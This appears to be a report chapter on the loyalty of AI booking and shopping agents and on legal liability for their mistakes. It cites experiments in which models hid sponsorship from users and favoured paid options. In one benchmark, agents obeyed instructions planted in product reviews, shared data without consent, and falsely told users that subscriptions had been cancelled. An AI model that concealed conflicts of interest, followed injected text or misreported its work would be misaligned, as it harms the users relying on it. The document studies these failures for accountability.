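In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that paid no commission. The models often suggested a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight, but on average the models concealed the sponsorship in 65% of the cases where they suggested the alternative. Checking the facts in such a reply would not tell Maya why the flight was included.

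In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ten open models and two of OpenAI's, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% and 53.0% of the time. They also varied the size of the commission for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the fare changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points. So the model was following a hint to favour certain airlines, most often with wealthier users, rather than maximising the company's income.

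These experiments measure whether agents obey a provider's instruction, and they don't show that any provider gives one. A sentence or two in a prompt that the user never sees is enough to make an agent favour the provider, and a second instruction to serve the customer may not undo the first. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time, down from 45%. In Wu and colleagues' version of this test, GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored option more than 90% of the time.

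### Rankings, badges and sales copy

A provider with no commission can still supply an agent that other companies influence. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they created 500 versions of the page with random positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Three models each had to pick something suitable for a typical person. The researchers then fitted this model to the choices:

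P(agent chooses product j) = exp(Uⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

Uⱼ is a score that adds up the effects of the product's position, badges, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06 to the score. That multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^1.06, or about 2.9, so a 10% chance of purchase rises to 24.3%. The table shows how each change affects a product that starts with a 10% chance.

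| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents are slightly less likely to choose advertised products and much more likely to choose products the shop endorses. But the shop decides which products get its badge, and if it chose the ones that earned it the most money, the agents would be serving the shop's interests. Claude Sonnet 4 also chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. A sponsor that buys a better position can therefore gain much more from the position than it loses from the advertising label.

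Sellers can also influence agents through product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to agents, without inventing any features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the average gain in market share was between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points, and the largest was 23.6. A filter that looks for injected instructions would not catch a flattering description, because it contains no command.

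Some of these preferences are accidental. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly helped, and the bias persisted when they received a plain list instead of a web page. These are 2025 models, but *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) also found that six leading models were highly susceptible to nudges in an interface. More reasoning changed which nudges worked but did not remove the bias.

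### How much a clear instruction helps

The shoppers in that mock shop had vague instructions, so choosing a product with the badge did not conflict with the request. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) gave agents specific instructions to take the cheapest option that met the user's requirements, stay within budget, share only necessary data and ask before sharing two named details. The benchmark has 192 booking situations, each run once as a control and nine more times with a single change, such as a sponsored listing or an outdated memory. An agent succeeded only if it placed the right order, stayed within its authority, followed the user's rules about data and reported truthfully.

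Across 17 open-weight models, success rates ranged from 2% to 82%. A simple rule-based program scored 100% without asking any unnecessary questions, so the tasks were solvable.

The sponsored listing put a more expensive option at the top with the label "Best match for you", but that option's share of bookings rose only from 11% to 12%. A countdown and a scarcity banner raised it to 14%. Reviews containing instructions for AI assistants to book the more expensive option did more harm, raising its share from 12% to 33%.

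Liu suggests that the decision rule may have protected the agents from the sponsored listing, but didn't test this by removing the rule. Maier and colleagues' flight experiment supports the idea. When they added a line to the user's message asking for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one, the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. An instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight and not discuss sponsorship, without the table, cut the rate to 2.4%, so the rule probably accounts for most of the reduction. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser cut it only to 20.1%.

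Maya should therefore ask for "the cheapest nonstop flight that lands before noon" rather than "a good flight". This works only if the agent can see that flight and she can state what she wants as a rule.

Even with clear rules, the agents sent a detail without asking in 22% of the control runs, although the user had asked to be consulted about it. Adding two "recommended" fields to the form raised the share of runs in which the agents sent unnecessary data from 2.4% to 58%. Platforms can profit from data as well as from sales, so an agent that buys the right flight may still serve the platform by giving it unnecessary data.

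Results were mixed when users were undecided or changed their minds. When the user's notes said that a preference was undecided and that the agent should ask, the agent asked in only 46% of runs. Adding a requirement partway through the task raised success by 10 points, but mainly because it ruled out most of the wrong options.

Liu also had agents cancel subscriptions on a site that offered a discount or a pause instead. When the user had ruled out offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, agents accepted 168 offers, and three models accounted for nearly all of them. Agents failed to cancel in 440 attempts, and in 184 of these they told the user that they had succeeded, so a real user would have kept paying.

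### What providers promise about advertising

Several assistants already carry advertising. Qiu and Mei collected the companies' official positions as of May 2026:

| Assistant | Stated position |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below the answer for some Free and Go users; ads don't influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, chosen using the whole conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and in some markets within the overview |
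| Meta AI | Conversations may affect ads across Meta's services; no paid placement in the chat disclosed |
| Perplexity | An algorithm ranks products; advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No ads, no influence by advertisers and no unrequested product placements |

Providers can reasonably argue that commercial relations need not bias results. Advertising can fund the service for users who don't subscribe. Qiu and Mei add that people with little time may benefit when a system shows them relevant products, and that a provider needs its users' trust to keep them. A fee doesn't have to favour one seller. If every airline paid Maya's provider $10 per ticket, the provider would earn the same from the $430 flight as from the $590 one. With a 4% commission, it would earn $17.20 from the first and $23.60 from the second. Even the flat fee gives the provider a reason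 to avoid airlines that pay nothing, whereas a subscription paid by Maya does not.

Keeping ads apart from answers works for a chatbot. An audit cited in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT places its ads below the generated text. But an agent that buys a ticket returns a single choice, with no space beneath it for an alternative labelled as an ad. Maya therefore needs a promise about how the agent ranks offers, and some way to check that the agent keeps it.

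The provider may not control all the advertising that its agent reads. Pouryousef and colleagues searched 101,363 public servers that offer tools to agents and found evidence of ads on 0.57% of them. The count leaves out servers that require a login. Of 6,499 ads, only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Many servers returned different ads when a query showed intent to buy.

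### Testing the remedies

Disclosure is the mildest remedy. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) quotes the US Federal Trade Commission's position that promotional messages are deceptive if consumers can't identify them as advertising and are misled into thinking they are independent. When an agent passes on an advertisement, the model can leave out the label. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools attach the label to each item as structured data, so that the program can show it to the user whatever the model writes.

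Maya would learn from this that the airline pays her provider, but not that a $430 flight exists. An approval screen that also showed the cheapest flight meeting her conditions would help her more. Labels also work poorly for subtler influence. Qiu and Mei point out that a model can change its emphasis or leave out an option, and then there is no single item to label.

A legal duty of loyalty would go further. In US agency law, as Riedl and Desai explain, a human agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not profit from the position. If you give someone $10,000 to buy goods and the goods turn out to cost $9,000, the buyer can't keep the difference. The duty exists partly because nobody can list every forbidden act in advance. US investment advisers owe their clients a similar duty, and brokers must act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, although neither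 rule bans commissions outright.

The duty would have to bind a company, not the software. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* proposes such a duty for the provider. It also describes an arrangement in which a consumer group or another intermediary runs the agent under its own identity and becomes the user's legal agent. But a duty deters breaches only if someone can discover them, and Maya doesn't know about the $430 flight. The law would need to make providers record the offers each agent saw and the reasons for its choice.

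Maya could avoid the provider's conflict by running an agent herself. She would write its instructions, and nobody would earn a commission from them. The platform's ranking, the sellers' descriptions and the model's own habits would still affect its choices. She might also get a worse agent. Liu's benchmark tested 17 models of the kind that users can run themselves, and only two succeeded more than half the time. The two smallest Gemma 4 models, which need the least computing power, succeeded 10% and 23% of the time. A consumer group could run an agent on a stronger model and still avoid the conflict, provided that it charged its members fees instead of taking commissions from sellers.

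Another possibility is to separate advice from execution. One service, paid by Maya, would compare the flights and recommend the best. A second would buy exactly that flight. The adviser would then gain nothing from a more expensive ticket, and ordinary code could check that the purchase matched the advice. The adviser could still have an undisclosed deal with an airline, and it would still read whatever the platform showed it. None of these experiments tests such a split. The closest test is of a filter that Liu placed between the platform and two models to remove promotional labels, banners, reviews and optional form fields. It raised success by only 4 to 5 percentage points, partly because it couldn't make the agents ask for consent.

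### Detecting disloyalty from outside

Before she approves the payment, Maya can run one independent search and ask her agent to list the flights it rejected, with prices. Finding one cheaper flight is weak evidence of bias, since the fare may have changed or the agent may have made a mistake. An auditor can get better evidence from paired offers, where the agent gets the same request and the same flights twice, and only the airline paying the provider changes. Some choices will change by chance, but if the agent is unbiased, they should move towards the paying airline as often as away from it.

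If a is the share of pairs in which the choice moves towards the paying airline and b the share in which it moves away, then

pairs needed ≈ 7.84 × (a + b) ÷ (a − b)²

for a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real bias. A large bias, with a at 15% and b at 5%, takes about 160 pairs. With a at 6% and b at 4%, the auditor needs about 1,960. Without pairing, it would take roughly 9,800 bookings in each of two groups to tell a rate of 50% from one of 52%.

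A bias of two percentage points would cost Maya an average of $3.20 per booking if each affected ticket cost $160 too much. She would never notice the difference in five flights a year, but over a million bookings, customers would pay an extra $3.2 million.

The auditor should record which flight the agent booked and not rely on another model to judge the agent's replies. When Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge.

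The greater difficulty is that an outsider can't switch the commission off. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between the probability that a system recommends a product with the commercial intervention and the probability without it, and only the provider can run both versions. An outsider could swap the airlines' names between two otherwise identical offers, but any difference in the recommendations may come from a bias towards one brand that has nothing to do with the commission. Repeating the test before and after a partnership begins would help to separate the two explanations, if the partnership is public and the model hasn't changed in the meantime.

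Nobody can yet certify that an agent is loyal. A test that finds no bias rules out only biases large enough for it to detect, in the markets and for the kinds of customer it covered. The result may also stop holding after the next update. Maier and colleagues measured a rate of 45% for GPT-4o where Wu and colleagues' results implied about 71%, and they suspect that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. Paired tests also require offers that differ only in price or commission, and most real offers differ in other ways. If the $590 flight leaves at 9 a.m. and the $430 one at 5 a.m., an auditor can't tell which one a loyal agent would choose without knowing how much more Maya would pay to leave later.

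## Who is legally responsible for what the agent does

Whether Maya's agent was disloyal or made a mistake, she may end up with a ticket she can't use, and somebody has to bear the cost. Because the agent isn't a legal person, the law has to treat its act as someone else's, such as Maya's or the provider's. This matters even when nothing goes wrong, because if the booking were nobody's act, the airline would hold a reservation that no one had promised to pay for.

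Courts have long attributed the acts of human agents to the people they act for. Lawyers disagree about how much of that law should apply to software.

### Actual and apparent authority

Under US common law, an agency relationship begins when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. *Actual authority* covers what the principal has told the agent to do and whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai give the example of an assistant who must send a document overnight for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. He may choose a $95 courier over the $75 post if the post has been unreliable, even though nobody told him which to use. If he spends $150, he has exceeded his authority and may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

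*Apparent authority* protects the people the agent deals with. It exists when something the principal said or did gives them reason to believe that the agent is authorised. Suppose the bakery has told a wholesaler that an employee handles its orders, and her agent orders $2,600 worth of flour although the bakery allows her to spend only $2,000 a month. If the wholesaler doesn't know about the limit, the bakery will probably have to pay, and can then take the matter up with her. If the agent had presented a credential that stated the limit, the wholesaler could not reasonably have believed that the bakery had authorised the order.

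A principal who has to pay the third party can try to recover the money from a human agent, but not from a software agent. If Maya's agent buys a $640 ticket and apparent authority binds her to it, she can't recover the extra $40 because the agent never consented to act for her, it owns nothing and she can't sue it.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law useful for identifying what can go wrong, since software agents, like human agents, have discretion, may be disloyal and may have information that their principals lack. But he warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. He therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, including rules on liability.

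Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid rather than applying it to software directly, and look to software engineering for ways to avoid those harms. The law deters a human agent from overspending by threatening a penalty, whereas a merchant's system can reject a request it doesn't permit. They consider such controls arguably stronger than legal discipline. Their argument is persuasive for the $640 ticket, but the same system would accept a $430 ticket for the wrong weekend, and somebody would still have to pay for it.

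*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 conference, argues that the analogy between software agents and legal agents misleads consumers, who may assume that their agent owes them loyalty and care, as a lawyer would. The paper concludes that the provider is the only plausible legal agent and should take full responsibility for what the software does. It also points out that some agents don't act for the user. A user who asks an airline's own agent for a cheap flight is a customer dealing with the airline, however helpful the agent seems.

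### Contracts that no person has read

The law on whether software can make a contract is more settled than the law on its mistakes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) dates from 1999, and every US state except New York has adopted it. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can act "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person looked at the terms. The Act treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an agent under agency law.

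One part of UETA's rule on errors applies when the parties have agreed on a procedure to detect errors and only one of them follows it. The party that followed it can undo an error that the procedure would have caught. Consumer Reports gives the example of a retailer that has agreed to check a spending limit for a consumer's agent. If the retailer skips the check and the agent overspends, the consumer could reverse the purchase.

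The Act also protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, such as ordering 11 items instead of one, if the program gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the mistake promptly and return what she received without having benefited from it. Merchants can't remove this protection in their terms, and Loyal Agent Evals, a framework for testing agents against legal duties, calls it a "non-waivable floor".

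This protection may not help Maya, because the Act refers to an error made by an individual, and her agent filled in the airline's form. A court might still treat the agent's error as hers, since the agent is her tool. The protection may also not apply if the airline's page showed a summary before payment, because the agent then had a chance to correct the date.

Courts have also held people to what their programs did under ordinary contract law. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency platform led trading programs to exchange ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The platform reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so. The majority decided whether one side had knowingly exploited the other's mistake by asking what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, since the program could only carry out his rules. That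 test is hard to apply to an LLM agent, because nobody wrote a rule for each of its choices.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes it as extending UETA's principle to cross-border trade. Under the model law, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the software's act counts as the act of whoever uses it for that purpose. However, the other party can't rely on an act that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. An airline that received an order for 40 seats in Maya's name should suspect a mistake, but it would have no reason to suspect one in an order for one seat on the wrong weekend. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

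### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling on a company's AI, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a chatbot that gave false information. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay him the difference because its policy didn't allow such claims after travel.

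Air Canada argued, in effect, before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another.

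Riedl and Desai describe this chatbot as having authorised a lower fare, but the tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who relies on it. It did not decide whether a chatbot can bind a company to a contract. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Its reasoning would help Maya if the airline's agent had promised her a free checked bag, but it would help her less if her own agent then accepted a signed offer that charged $25 for the bag.

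Later US rulings have attributed software's acts to different parties. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed on the theory that Workday, whose software screened applications, was the legal agent of the employers using that software. This theory gives the software company the role that *Agents Aren't Agents* recommends, but the ruling came early in the case and concerned employment law. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the one who had accessed the site. Neither court had to decide who pays when a customer's own agent buys the wrong thing.

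### A genuine ticket for the wrong weekend

Suppose again that Maya's conference runs over two weekends. This time she tells her agent to book a flight for the second, allows it to pay up to $600 without asking, and goes to teach. The agent buys a nonrefundable $430 ticket for the first weekend, and the airline issues it. Maya notices the mistake two days later. By then she has missed the window under US rules, which require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours or to let customers cancel free of charge within 24 hours, if they book at least a week before the flight.

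The agent, the account and the ticket are all genuine, so this isn't fraud. FBT Gibbons' *Agentic Commerce Series* (Mondaq, 2026) calls such purchases "misauthorized". The merchant relied on legitimate signals and the user did delegate something, but she can reasonably say she never agreed to the result.

Her first thought may be to ask her bank for the money. A separate legal alert on Mondaq sets out the US rules, which depend on how the agent paid:

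| Type of payment | When it counts as authorised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account | She gave the agent her credentials, even if it then exceeded her instructions | The bank owes Maya nothing, unless she had already told it that she had withdrawn permission or it broke its own security procedures |
| Consumer credit card | The person who paid had actual, implied or apparent authority | The payment probably counts as authorised, but Maya can dispute a purchase that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed |
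| Commercial payment order or wire transfer | The bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The payment generally binds the customer, such as the bakery, even if nobody authorised it |

Maya has the best chance of getting her money back if she paid by credit card. If she claims that she never accepted the ticket, the card issuer must investigate and may credit her account, in which case the airline usually bears the loss. The alert predicts that some buyers will dispute charges this way when they merely dislike what their agent chose. Maya's complaint is more serious, but the airline delivered exactly what her agent ordered.

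Her claim against the airline itself is weak. UETA makes the contract binding even though she never read it, and US courts rarely release people from contracts because of their own mistakes unless the other side knew or should have known. A signed mandate naming the second weekend would strengthen her claim, but without one, the airline saw an ordinary order. According to PYMNTS, retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own.

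That leaves the provider, whose software made the mistake. According to the alert, statutes don't settle whether the provider is liable, so courts must apply common-law principles case by case. Maya could argue that the provider broke its contract, was negligent, or acted as her legal agent and exceeded its authority. But the contract will often protect the provider. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that terms of service can require arbitration, rule out class actions and cap liability. Many US courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Even with a good case, few people would spend months trying to recover $430.

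The facts of Maya's case are at least clear, because she named the weekend. The alert describes a harder case, in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The passenger could say that a usable connection was an implied condition, and the provider could reply that she never mentioned it. Wagman observes that no existing rule sets out how to divide such a loss among the user, the provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options and the payment company.

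### The position in the European Union

EU law gives Maya stronger rights as a consumer, but it doesn't clearly entitle her to the $430 either. Under the Payment Services Directive, a bank must refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, and a record that someone used her card doesn't by itself prove that she authorised the payment. But if she agreed to pay this airline, a mistake about the date doesn't obviously make the payment unauthorised. The directive doesn't specify how to treat consent that she gave in advance to an agent with discretion.

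The Consumer Rights Directive lets people withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. If Maya's agent ordered the wrong washing machine, she could send it back. The right doesn't cover passenger transport, so she can't use it to cancel the flight.

A new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly includes software. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, but must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can presume this in some circumstances. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so Maya might have a claim if a defective agent wiped her family photographs. It doesn't cover purely financial losses such as a useless ticket,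 and the bakery can't claim because it isn't an individual.

Her best argument against the provider is probably that the service was faulty. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 requires a digital service to match its description and perform as consumers can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, she can demand a repair, a price reduction or, for a serious fault, an end to the contract. A reduction in a monthly subscription fee may be far less than $430, and the directive leaves further compensation to national law. EU rules on unfair terms would make it harder for the provider to exclude that compensation in its contract. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

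### Which records would settle a dispute

The outcome may depend on who kept records of what Maya said and what the agent did with it. As with the unwanted shirt, each party would have only part of the evidence.

| Record | Who is likely to have it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's instruction | The provider | Whether she named the weekend |
| The options the agent saw | The provider | Whether a suitable flight was available, and at what price |
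| The terms it accepted | The airline | Whether the fare was refundable and which law governs the contract |
| Her approval, or the limits she set in advance | The wallet or payment company | Whether she saw the date before the payment |

The provider holds the two records that matter most to Maya's claim, and those records may weaken its defence. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that companies facing liability might discard logs or scatter them among separate systems. A rule that missing records count against the provider would remove the incentive to do so. Maya can also protect herself by keeping a copy of her instruction outside the agent's account.

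The Legal Context Protocol is meant to preserve the terms. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, launched it in June 2026 with the software company Integra Ledger. An airline that adopts the protocol publishes a small file at a fixed address on its website, which in simplified form might contain:

```
terms:       address of the fare conditions
hash:        computed from those exact conditions
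acceptance:  required
disputes:    which body decides, and under which law
returns:     address for refund requests
```

Before paying, the agent fetches the conditions and checks that they match the hash. The program records the hash with the payment, and both sides keep a copy of the text. If the airline later claims that different conditions applied, Maya can compute the hash of her copy and compare it with the recorded one. The Legal Context Protocol website describes four levels: a file that an agent only reads, a recorded hash, a digital signature, and links with services such as escrow and dispute resolution.

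PYMNTS reports that the protocol halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. The association contradicts this, describing the protocol as an audit trail that doesn't slow or block a deal. The association also says the protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable.

At the lowest level, an agent that makes a purchase implicitly consents to the terms. An agent could therefore commit Maya to arbitration in another state under conditions she has never seen, and the record would help the airline prove it. Her agent's program should at least show her such clauses before it pays. The record proves nothing about the weekend, because the protocol stores the airline's terms but not her instruction or the agent's reasons for its choice.

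Even a complete log of an agent's actions may not settle a dispute over whether they were authorised. FBT Gibbons' article on authority, also on Mondaq, describes an office that told its agent to reorder "the usual" printer toner. The toner was out of stock, so the agent bought a substitute from a new merchant and paid extra for overnight delivery. It stayed within its spending limit and followed its substitution rule. Nobody disputes these facts, but they don't show whether "the usual" allowed a new supplier.

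The same could happen to Maya if she asked only for "the conference weekend". Suppose the log shows that the agent read the programme, saw that the main lectures were on the first weekend and booked that one. Maya's talk was on the second weekend, as an email in her mailbox would have shown. She thinks the agent should have checked her email or asked her, and the provider thinks the agent's choice was reasonable. A court could judge a human assistant by long experience of what competent assistants do, but it has no comparable standard for software that reads a whole programme in seconds and may miss what a colleague would know. The agent's explanation would again be weak evidence.

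### Proposals for deciding who pays

Wagman suggests settling liability in advance, for example by placing it on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose 1% of bookings are for the wrong weekend, which at Maya's fare costs users an average of $4.30 per booking. If the provider can check the dates against the user's instruction for five cents, it should do so or pay for the loss. But if the user never named the weekend, she could have prevented the loss more easily by adding two words, so she would bear it.

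The easiest precaution depends on the mistake, so people would have to litigate each case to find out who should have taken it. Wagman cites the rule that made companies without chip-card technology pay for certain counterfeit fraud. That rule worked because anyone could check whether a shop had the right terminal. A similar rule for agents would need an equally simple test. The provider might pay if a purchase breaks a condition that the user put in writing, and the user might bear the loss otherwise. The provider would then pay if the user had named a weekend in writing and the agent booked a different one, but the passenger would bear the loss from a one-hour connection if they hadn't set a minimum time in writing.

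Making the provider liable for all its agent's mistakes would protect that passenger too, and would give the provider a strong reason to reduce errors, since only the provider can change the software. The best objection is that the provider would also have to pay for losses caused by users' vague instructions and changes of mind. The provider could respond by requiring the user to approve everything the agent does. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that such approvals let a provider present a harmful result as the user's own decision, so the user would do more work and end up liable again.

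Insurance could pay Maya without anyone having to prove fault. With a million bookings a year, a 1% error rate and a $430 fare, claims would come to $4.3 million. If errors were independent, the total would rarely differ from this by more than $100,000. But agents that use the same model have the same faults, and an update that made them misread every date for one day would add about $1.2 million in claims. Insurers would need to know how often such failures happen, and nobody has many years of data on them. A policy that paid for every wrong booking would also leave users with less reason to give clear instructions.

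*Law-Following AI* proposes agents that would have legal duties of their own and would refuse to break the law even for their principals. Such an agent would be a "legal actor" but not a legal person, because it would have duties but no rights. The article leaves open which laws agents should have to follow, and argues that the case is strongest where they do the work of government officials. It presents this design as a complement to liability. Maya would still need liability rules, because an agent that books the wrong weekend in good faith breaks no criminal law, and an agent with duties but no assets can't refund her ticket.

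Legal personality would let an agent own money, make contracts in its own name and be the defendant when Maya sues. The law already gives this status to companies, which don't have minds either, and *Agents Aren't Agents* mentions Wyoming's law on companies run through software as a possible step in that direction. But a provider could give each agent a legal identity and no money, and Maya could then win her case without being paid. Lawmakers could require every agent to hold enough capital or insurance, but the provider would have to fund this, so it would be simpler to make the provider liable directly.
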